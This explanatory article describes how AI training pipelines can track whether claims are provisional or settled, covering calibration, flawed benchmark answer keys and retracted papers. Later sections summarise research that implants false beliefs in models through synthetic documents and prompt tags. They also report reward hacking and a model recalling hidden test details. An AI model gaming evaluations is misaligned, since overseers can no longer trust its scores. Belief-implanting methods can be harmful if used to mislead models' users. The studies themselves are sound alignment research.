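# Keeping provisional and settled claims apart in AI training signals and model outputs

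## What provisional and settled mean for a training pipeline

Developers train a large language model, a program that produces text, first on very large collections of writing, then on worked examples, and then on scores that people or other programs give to its answers. This material mixes settled claims, such as the boiling point of water, with provisional ones, such as the result of one small drug trial. It also mixes labels chosen by every annotator (a person who judges training data, usually for pay) with labels that won by three votes to two. Unless someone records these differences, a model can learn them only from the wording, which can easily change between a laboratory's report and a chatbot's answer.

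A *provisional claim* is one that nobody has checked yet or whose evidence leaves real doubt. A *settled claim* has passed a stated standard of checking. People may rely on it until new evidence appears, but it is not necessarily certain. Similarly, the National Center for Science Education's *Definitions of Fact, Theory, and Law in Scientific Work* defines a scientific fact as a repeatedly confirmed observation that scientists accept as true for practical purposes but may later discard.

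There is also no sharp border between provisional and settled claims. The National Academies' *How Science Works* (2025), a guide for American judges, puts accepted and speculative science at the ends of a continuum. Its main example is the link between ozone loss and CFCs, a class of industrial chemicals. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed the link in 1974 from known chemistry and other people's measurements, without running an experiment. Other groups followed with laboratory tests, atmospheric models and field measurements. Some of the old measurements turned out to be wrong, and in 1985 a team reported far more thinning over Antarctica than anyone had expected. Courts now treat the link as fact, though no single study settled it. If a pipeline stores a status for each claim, someone has to decide where on the continuum a claim counts as settled and record that decision. The decision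 also depends on what the claim is used for. Engineers still rely on Newton's mechanics for bridges, although relativity has replaced it as an explanation. Mathematical claims are easier to classify because a proof settles a statement, given its axioms, in a way that observation cannot.

### Truth, evidence, wording and confidence

Suppose that a medical abstract contains the invented sentence "In a trial of 60 patients, drug X may lower relapse". Whether drug X lowers relapse is a fact about patients, whatever verb the abstract uses. It is also separate from the strength of the evidence. One trial of 60 people is thin support even if the drug works, just as Molina and Rowland's evidence was thin in 1974 even though they were right.

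*Expressed certainty* is how sure a text sounds. It depends on *epistemic markers*, the words and phrases that show how sure the speaker is or where the claim comes from. A *hedge* is a marker of doubt, such as "may". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, also count verbs such as "suggest" and attributions such as "according to". They treat expressed certainty as separate from both truth and calibration, and they have measured how often models shift it. *Certainty distortion* is their term for a change in expressed certainty when a rewrite should keep the meaning the same. If c is a text's certainty on a scale from 0 to 1, the shift is c(rewrite) − c(original). If "the drug may lower" rates 0.5 and "the drug lowers" rates 0.95, the shift is +0.45, even if the drug works.

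Strength of evidence also differs from probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses separate terms for the two. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, reserve "confidence", from "very low" to "very high", for the quality of the evidence and the agreement about it. They use "likelihood" for probabilities, so that "likely" means 66 to 100%. Under this guidance, IPCC authors should not treat confidence as a probability, or write "about as likely as not" when they lack knowledge. Someone might give a 50% chance both to a well-tested coin landing heads and to an unstudied drug working, but only the coin's figure is based on evidence. The IPCC kept this approach in its sixth assessment.

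Two more rules in the guidance carry over to language models. The first is that authors may state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, when the evidence is overwhelming. Readers will reasonably take an unqualified statement as settled, so deleting "may" from the drug X sentence makes a provisional claim look settled. The second is that authors should give a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each key finding. In a pipeline, this corresponds to *provenance*, the record of where a claim came from and what it derives from.

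Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, separate three meanings of a model's "confidence": the confidence inside the model, the confidence it states, and the confidence human readers take its wording to mean. Internal confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or from how consistently it repeats an answer. On multiple-choice questions, word probabilities matched accuracy best and stated percentages matched it worst. One possible reason is that stated confidence imitates the language of the training text, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports evidence of this. Hedges are no more reliable as a measure of confidence. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found markers of performed hesitancy, meaning hedging for show, at a density of 0.114 in model-written text, against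 0.057 and 0.058 in two groups of human texts. In tests with controlled stories, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, found that models' choice of hedging expressions was limited and not robust.

Researchers can check wording against internal confidence directly. *MetaFaith* (2025) splits an answer into N assertions, scores how decisively the text puts each one (dec) and how confident the model is in it (conf), and computes

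F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |dec − conf|.

The answer "Drug X is a tablet and lowers relapse" makes two assertions, each with a decisiveness of 0.95. If the model's internal confidence is 0.95 for the tablet and 0.55 for the effect, F is 1 − (0 + 0.40)/2 = 0.80. This fairly high average partly hides the overclaim about relapse. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes this "faithful calibration" from calibration in the usual sense, which compares confidence with correctness. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood and states it without hedging still gets a perfect faithfulness score.

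### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims made at that confidence are right. Only a batch of answers can be well or badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers ten questions with 80% confidence in each and gets six right. A well-calibrated model would get about eight right, so this one is overconfident by 20 points on this batch. Ten answers are weak evidence, though, because a model whose answers each had an 80% chance of being right would still get six or fewer about one time in eight. Sixty right out of a hundred would be much stronger evidence of overconfidence.

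The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Each right answer in the example scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64)/10 = 0.28. If the model had stated 60% each time, the average would have been 0.24. The overconfident model also did worse than a model that always states 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

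This is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. The expected plain distance between q and the outcome, by contrast, is generally not smallest when q equals p. With p at 0.6, stating 60% gives an expected distance of 0.48 and stating 100% gives 0.40, so training a model to minimize that distance would teach it to round its confidence up. Reward formulas built on the Brier score are designed to avoid this.

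A model that states 60% confidence in each of ten answers and gets six right is perfectly calibrated on this batch, but its stated confidence doesn't show which six to trust. The model could also *abstain*, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". If it abstained on exactly the four questions it got wrong, all six of its remaining answers would be right. But the Brier score doesn't cover unanswered questions, so whoever designs the test has to decide how much to penalize abstaining.

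### Doubt about the world, doubt about a label, and taste

The count of six right answers also depends on the answer key. If the key was out of date and two of the four "wrong" answers were in fact right, the model scored eight out of ten and its 80% was exactly calibrated. Doubt about a label is doubt about whether the person or program recorded the answer correctly. It is separate from doubt about the world, which here concerns the drug itself. An annotator can be quite sure that an abstract reports a tentative benefit even though the benefit remains uncertain, and a careless click can mislabel a settled fact such as the boiling point of water. Rechecking an item reduces doubt about its label, but reducing doubt about the drug takes data from more patients.

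Neither helps with questions of taste. Careful people differ on which of two answers about drug X has the kinder tone, and no trial will resolve the disagreement. Similarly, the National Academies say that researchers can measure how many people accept euthanasia, but that science cannot determine whether it is morally right.

Labels tend to blur the distinction between provisional and settled claims. A *hard label* names one answer as correct, while a *soft label* gives a probability, such as 0.7. Soft labels preserve more information, but without a note on its origin, a 0.7 may mean that seven in ten annotators chose the answer, that one annotator felt 70% sure, or that the evidence makes the claim 70% probable.

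*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) lists ambiguous items, subjective annotators and underspecified tasks as sources of disagreement, and criticises the common practice of presenting majority votes on subjective questions as objective truth. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, in which annotators say which of two model answers is better. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. By that count, better instructions or more careful labelling would not remove the disagreement on more than a fifth of all the examples.

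Sorting individual cases is harder. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that ambiguous items were roughly nine times more likely to carry a wrong label when the group's consensus counted as the truth. Measured against each annotator's own standard, the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items than on the rest. Annotators departed from the group on these items without thinking themselves mistaken. However, the study inferred ambiguity from the annotation patterns, so the factor of nine is partly a product of the method. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes similar circular reasoning, in which researchers infer from disagreement that a task is subjective and then excuse the disagreement on that basis.

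### The stages of training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides how developers build a general-purpose model into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean text, which includes removing duplicates and harmful material. In *pretraining*, the model works through billions or trillions of examples and, in the case of text, learns to predict what comes next. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) defines a generative model as a family of probability distributions whose parameters training adjusts until the model's distribution approximates that of the data. This definition does not include truth as a criterion, and a model that fits its corpus well will reproduce both the hedges and the overclaims in it.

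The next stage is *finetuning on examples*, in which people write or select good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. For *reward modelling*, annotators judge answers, often by picking the better of two, and developers train a *reward model* on those judgements to score new answers during training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model or from a program that checks the result. Such programs work well for mathematics and code. The final stage is *use*, when developers combine the model with search, filters and other software and release it.

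These steps can affect different kinds of confidence in opposite ways. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning (finetuning on requests and answers) made internal confidence less well calibrated but stated confidence better calibrated.

### Where "may" can vanish

The drug X sentence can lose its hedge before training starts. A hospital's press office announces "Drug X lowers relapse", and forty websites copy the line. Developers who filter for short, readable pages may keep several copies and drop the abstract. If they also have a model turn papers into study questions, "What does drug X do? It lowers relapse" enters the training text with no mention of the 60 patients.

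Suppose the pretraining data includes the abstract, which says "may lower", and forty pages that say "lowers". The model will then tend to predict "lowers". All forty pages go back to one trial, so the repetition adds no evidence, but without provenance nothing in the data distinguishes them from forty independent confirmations.

During finetuning, a writer has to supply an example answer to "Does drug X help?" Following instructions to be short and direct, the writer puts "Yes, it lowers relapse". This does more harm than one bad web page, because the model learns a way of answering that it will apply to other drugs.

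Labelling can also make a provisional claim look settled, in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose a source says that Drug X may lower relapse, but the form's designer drops "may" and asks annotators whether "Drug X lowers relapse" is true or false. Three of five choose true, and the pipeline stores a hard label. A soft label of 0.6 would have recorded the annotators' disagreement, but it would not have restored the uncertainty that the source expressed with "may".

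Annotators then compare two answers for the reward model. One is "Drug X may lower relapse, on the evidence of one small trial", and the other is "Drug X lowers relapse". If they prefer the second in a few thousand pairs like this, the reward model will score unhedged wording higher in general, and reinforcement learning will make it more common. An answer key can have the same effect without a reward model. If the key states the provisional claim as "lowers relapse" and the checking program looks for a match, "may lower relapse" can score zero, and so can "I don't know".

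Even a model that learned to preserve hedges during training can drop them in use. For example, a doctor asks for a one-line summary of the original abstract, and the model writes "Drug X lowers relapse". The software saves that line to memory. A month later, another program retrieves it and uses it to draft a patient leaflet, whose readers can't tell that the claim rests on a study of 60 patients. Once the leaflet is online, it can enter the next model's training text as another page that states the claim without the hedge.

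No one learned anything new about drug X at any point in this chain. A pipeline can also keep a hedge too long. If a trial of 6,000 patients later confirms the effect and the claim meets the pipeline's standard, the old "may" understates what doctors know, and a pipeline that preserves every hedge by rule will keep presenting an effective treatment as uncertain.

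## Deciding whether a claim or an answer key is settled

The pipeline's developers choose the standard for calling a claim settled, and that standard determines whether a trial of 6,000 patients is enough to drop the "may" from a claim about drug X. They should choose it before they label anything, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick one that fits the labels they already have. The usual standards are a formal proof, a replication, agreement among experts, and a second independent source. These take very different amounts of work, and each misses different mistakes.

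### What each standard costs and misses

Formal proof is the strictest standard. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which in practice takes a computer. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. It appeals to people because they have to repeat fewer checks by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Formal proof used to take too much work for routine use. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

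Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and an AI system could correctly disprove it, but that would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem. SeqFan's *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), a thread on a mailing list about number sequences, includes a real mix-up of this kind. A reader rejected one AI agent's disproof because the agent had confused two sequences.

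In advanced mathematics, checking the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. Running the check can also take a lot of memory and computing power. The author ran out of memory on the Fermat proof and could compile it only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, which can let an invalid proof through.

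The natural standard for a claim that drug X works is replication, in which other researchers run a new trial, because no proof can show that a drug works. Suppose that one in ten candidate drugs works, that a trial detects a working drug 80% of the time, and that a useless drug passes 5% of the time. After one positive trial, the probability that the drug works is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. After two positive trials, it is 0.064/(0.064 + 0.00225), or 97%. The second trial costs at least as much as the first. The calculation also assumes that the trials' errors are independent. If both teams use the same faulty questionnaire to measure relapse, the second result adds much less.

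Citations are a poor substitute for replication. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that a May 2025 paper that found large benefits for students from ChatGPT was cited hundreds of times before its publisher retracted it over doubts about the findings.

Requiring a second independent source is the quickest standard to apply, because a program can search for one in seconds. It is harder to establish that the sources are independent. The forty copies of the hospital's line about drug X, for example, are not. A pipeline that doesn't record provenance shouldn't use this standard.

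Expert agreement can be used for questions that are hard to settle any other way, such as whether a test of a computer program is fair. It takes skilled people's time, and it doesn't catch problems that all the experts overlook. Developers of coding benchmarks have found that there can be many of these.

### Answer keys that were wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. A model receives a code repository and a description of a fault, then writes a fix. The answer key is a set of tests that the model can't see, which the fix must pass. To build the set, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) were confident that only 5 to 10% of the remaining problems were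 flawed. They extrapolated from a sample of 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid.

The estimate was too low. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious flaws. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble solving. But those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

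In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One description mentioned a single fault, but its tests checked the repair of three. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although the text below still gives the old estimate of 5 to 10%.

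Using tests like these as a training reward penalises correct fixes and rewards models for guessing hidden details. A model can also remember the details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one task that required an unmentioned parameter, its written reasoning included the software version that had introduced the parameter.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers reviewed each task that an automated filter had flagged. They judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, at least ten points of that score came from broken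 tasks, even if the models passed every sound one. Some of the tests accepted incomplete fixes, so a faulty key can also make wrong answers look right.

Expert-written answers can be wrong too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer from the expert who contributed it. The team initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong. When they checked with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and after the corrections Astra was right in all of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50, and each error left in the key would have lowered that score by two percentage points. The team also found two questions that left conventions open, and widened the key to accept the conventions that models had used. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good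 Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, also found broken evaluations when experts regraded leading physics benchmarks.

Faulty keys do particular damage when developers train a model to state its confidence. Suppose a model gives the right answer with 95% confidence, but the key has a wrong answer. The model's Brier score is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, when it should be (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. Enough of these cases will train the model to state lower confidence on questions where it is right and the key is wrong.

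When a strong model repeatedly gives the same answer and it differs from the key, developers should recheck the key before they train on it. This check will miss a wrong key that matches the model's answer, which may happen if the model learned from the same mistaken text that the key's author used. Keys that a model estimated need at least as much checking as keys that an expert wrote.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

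On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the manuscripts along with protocols for revising and citing them. Anyone who trains a model on them has to decide which results to treat as settled.

The obvious marker of a settled result is Lean code, which came with about 45% of the papers in OpenAI's release. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, puts a "Lean" badge on results that have it and repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

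OpenAI withdrew three papers on October 7 because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). Three withdrawals among roughly 400 papers without Lean code is less than 1%, and Xena still counted only three on November 12. This figure is a minimum because it covers only the errors that someone has found.

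A pipeline should store a status for each theorem rather than each paper, because a paper's Lean code may cover only some of its results. A rule that counted every paper with Lean code as settled and every other paper as provisional would have kept all three withdrawn papers out of the settled group, but it would also have let in results that Lean never checked. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4, so only the corollary meets the standard of formal proof so far.

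It should also store whether anyone has compared the formal statement with the one in the paper. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that these matched for the release. A month later, Xena's author wrote that people had not finished the checks for many of the papers, but saw no reason to expect failures.

The withdrawals also show why provenance matters. The record for each of the two dependent papers should name the construction that the paper relies on, so that finding a fault in the construction immediately changes the status of both. Without that link, a pipeline might have counted the three papers as separate sources that supported one another.

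### Retracted and outdated claims

A retraction removes support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, ChatGPT may still help students learn, and the main theorems of OpenAI's three withdrawn papers may still be true. A retracted claim should usually be treated as provisional again, unless the retraction notice gives evidence against it.

Models don't reliably tell users when a paper has been retracted. The AI Incident Database reproduces a news report on a test by Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and colleagues. They asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The researchers noted that the model may not have recognised the retractions. This was a small test of one older model, so it is weak evidence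 of how often current models make the mistake. The danger for readers is still clear, because the cited paper exists and they will find the retraction notice only if they look it up.

Developers can catch some retracted papers before training by having a program compare the identifiers in the training corpus with the Retraction Watch database, which had more than 58,000 retractions (Retraction Watch, 2025). The database is now part of Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly papers. The program will miss copies without an identifier, and a preprint may carry no retraction notice. It will also miss later papers that repeat the claim, and the retracted ChatGPT study had hundreds of citations. If developers simply delete the study, the model may see only texts that treat its result as fact.

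An outdated claim is a different problem, because it was right when someone wrote it. The claim that nobody has a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was true in 2025 but has been false since September 2026. Nobody will retract the older texts that make it, and no database lists them. Benchmarks go out of date in the same way. Chandra and colleagues chose physics problems whose answers were not public, but someone published one of the solutions after the experiments. Adding a date to the claim or question solves much of this. "As of 2025, nobody had a complete formal proof" stays true, and a test question that begins "As of June 2026" keeps the same answer.

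Claims also go out of date at different rates. The boiling point of water needs no regular review, but the best score on a benchmark may need one every month. The same is true of the facts that an agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) stores in its memory.

### A status record for drug X

A simple record needs a status, the evidence, a date, and a note on what would change the status. The status should name the standard, because a claim could otherwise be called "settled" on the basis of anything from a formal proof to two web pages. The record should also keep the source's exact wording, so people can see whether a later version dropped the hedge. The standard and date below are invented, as is the trial.

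| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Drug X lowers relapse. Source wording: "In a trial of 60 patients, drug X may lower relapse". |
| Status | Provisional. Standard for settled: positive results in two independent trials, at least one with 1,000 patients or more. |
| Evidence | One trial of 60 patients. The hospital's announcement and forty web pages repeat this trial and add no evidence. |
| Date | Last checked December 5, 2026. Next check due in June 2027. |
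| What would change it | Upwards: a positive independent trial with at least 1,000 patients. Downwards: a retraction, or a large trial that finds no benefit. |

The statement "a trial of 60 patients reported that drug X may lower relapse" needs its own record. It counts as settled once someone has checked it against the abstract, and it stays true even if drug X turns out not to lower relapse.

If the trial of 6,000 patients succeeds, the developers change the status to settled and enter the new evidence and date. They should keep the old entry, because it lets them find the labels, answer keys and training examples they made while the claim was provisional.

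## Marking a claim's status in training documents

A status record stores the word "provisional" in a database, where the model never sees it. Developers could also write the status into the training text, for example by putting "The following claim is provisional" above the abstract on drug X. This helps only if the model learns the label along with the claim. In one set of experiments, models trained on documents labelled false mostly learned the claims anyway.

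### Documents that say they are false

The experiments used *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), a way of changing what a model treats as true. Researchers write several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true. A second model writes thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then finetune the first model on these documents as if they were more pretraining text. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) notes that alignment researchers have widely adopted SDF to build models with known faults, so they can study bad behaviour and test remedies.

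In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used SDF to implant 24 false claims of four kinds, usually one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each standard run mixed 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

| Kind of claim | What the model knew before | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Nothing that contradicts it | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
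| Before the knowledge cutoff | Reports of the real event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Basic science or history that contradicts it | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

"Belief" here means the model treats the claim as it treats things it learned in pretraining. Suppose the false claim is that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that believes this claim should use 450°F when writing software for a smart oven, and should allow for hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It should also keep to the claim when another model argues against it for four turns. Its internal activations for the claim should resemble those for true statements, which the team checked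 with probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations.

SDF without disclaimers did well on most of these tests, but belief in egregious claims was brittle. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The team then put disclaimers at the top of every document. The shortest described the document as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan", and the longest summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Slocum and colleagues report that the disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims but had "little to no impact" on the more plausible ones. Disclaimers in training conversations gave the same pattern. When the team asked whether the documents were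 trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false.

The training formula suggests why this happens. In pretraining-style finetuning, the model adjusts its parameters to lower

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the token at position t. A disclaimer adds to the earlier tokens on the right of the bar, but the tokens that the model has to predict still state the false claim, and a model that has absorbed the claim predicts them better. Nothing in the formula penalises the model for repeating the claim later without the disclaimer.

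This applies to egregious claims too, so the difference probably comes from what the model already knew. The paper's appendix fits that explanation, since the probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted belief after training fairly well (r² near 0.6 on most measures). Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and adding more documents increased belief more for egregious claims. For one egregious claim, the rate of belief fell from 80% to 50% when the model trained for equally long on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000. A disclaimer on an egregious claim agrees with much of the model's earlier training, but when the claim is plausible, the model has learned little else that contradicts the documents.

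The disclaimers had the least effect on plausible claims. "Drug X lowers relapse" is plausible, and so are most provisional claims, since researchers seldom run trials of ideas that contradict basic science.

In one intervention that did work, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose opening instructions gave the false story, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the instructions for the test, the model no longer believed the story. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary truthful answers. Placing the same instructions above documents reduced belief but didn't fully prevent it. The longest disclaimer had also summarised the false story, so the summary alone can't account for the difference. The method has limited use in a pipeline, though, because developers want a model to learn that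 one small trial favoured drug X, and pretending would teach it to keep the whole matter out of its normal answers.

"Provisional" is also a harder label than "false", because the right response is to give the claim an intermediate probability, which these tests didn't measure. Training on 40,000 documents about one claim is far more concentrated than ordinary pretraining. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* lists narrowness, lower realism and damage to capabilities among the known limitations of SDF. SDF can also fail to change behaviour as intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) as compatible with good behaviour, but reward hacking still led to wider misbehaviour. Other models, other wordings of the label or full pretraining could give different results from those Slocum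 and colleagues found.

### Tags for reliable and unreliable sources

A disclaimer relies on the model applying a label whose meaning it already knows. Developers could instead let the model learn a label's meaning from examples, as people learn which newspaper to trust. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

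In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source and the rest means that xyz is Cleopatra. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data ("What did xyz do? Queen"), and definitions with a second tag never did. The model was finetuned on this material, then on new definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which were right. It still learned more from the definitions with the reliable tag. Because the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned the difference in the first round.

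These experiments all used toy data, and the effect was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. It became noticeable at about one billion parameters and weakened when the model processed more examples per update. For reasons that remain unexplained, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag when asked directly for the name behind an alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried "is" and "is not" in place of random tags, without the first round of training. The model then did better on the "is" statements when asked who an alias was, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived.

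The team also checked whether the model stored the tag with the fact. When the tag came before the alias, a probe on the model's activations could not identify which tag the alias's definition had carried. The tag had influenced how much the model absorbed, but there was no sign that the model could later retrieve a definition's source. When the tag came after the alias, as in "xyz qwerty Cleopatra", the probe succeeded. A likely reason is that a language model learns to predict what comes next, so it learns to predict a tag that follows the alias but not one that precedes it.

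A pipeline could put a claim's status between the subject and the claim, as in "Drug X, on provisional evidence from one trial, lowers relapse." A model would then have to predict the status every time it trains on such a sentence about drug X. Slocum and colleagues instead put their disclaimers at the top of the document, before any mention of the subject. The probe result is a reason to test putting the status after the subject, but it comes from random strings in one small model and doesn't show that this would work for real sentences.

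Ordinary signs of credibility had less effect than the artificial tags. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their synthetic documents so that the false claims came from well-known people and institutions, from invented ones, or from nobody in particular. Belief was the same in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered it on some measures, but also made the documents more generic. Stating the claim directly and consistently across documents had more effect. The two studies' results are compatible because Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model a first round of training in which the tag perfectly predicted whether a definition was right. When the tag was right only half the time, it had no effect. Real institutions are never as consistent as the artificial source, and web text seldom indicates which of their claims turned out to be wrong.

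Tags can also change when a model mentions a claim, with little effect on whether the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues put a fixed marker before each synthetic document and did not train the model to predict the marker. Together with the ordinary web pages, this made the model mention the implanted claim less often in unrelated conversations but weakened its belief only a little. A developer who checked only how often the claim came up could wrongly conclude that the tag had kept the model from believing it.

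A tag that states the claim itself can have a larger effect. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) finetuned a model on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by a tag stating the document's claim. They wanted the model to believe any claim placed in the tag, which is the opposite of what a warning label is for. With 10,000 training claims, the model acted on a new claim in the tag, without mentioning the tag, in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model.

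They also measured how well the models told real things from invented ones, by taking the average probability of "real" for 24 real names and subtracting the average for 24 fictional names. The model trained with the tag kept most of the original model's ability to do this, while ordinary SDF weakened it. Tying a claim to a tag therefore seems to limit the damage to the model's other knowledge. The method also used ordinary conversations with an empty tag or no tag, which taught the model to answer as before when no claim was present.

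### Source metadata in pretraining

Developers already have one kind of tag for most web pages, the address, which their collections record. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, above each document. They trained the model to predict only the document, and left out the addresses for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for standard training, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the model trained with addresses scored 38.5%. Standard training scored 35.2% after 160 billion tokens and 37.8% after 240 billion, so most of the gain may come from more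 efficient learning in general.

The model learned to connect web addresses with kinds of answer. On one set of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address in the prompt, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. But Gao and colleagues found the same gain in training efficiency when they replaced each address with a random code. Grouping pages from the same site was enough to produce the gain, without any information about the site's reputation.

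Later work looked at labels that are closer to a status. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses sped up pretraining, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then found that the quality scores, which rate a page's educational value from 0 to 5, had been too coarse. Scores rounded to whole numbers, which left three levels in the data, had no effect. Scores with one decimal place let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match the performance of a standard 100-billion-token run, as addresses did. Using both together gave no further gain by the end of training.

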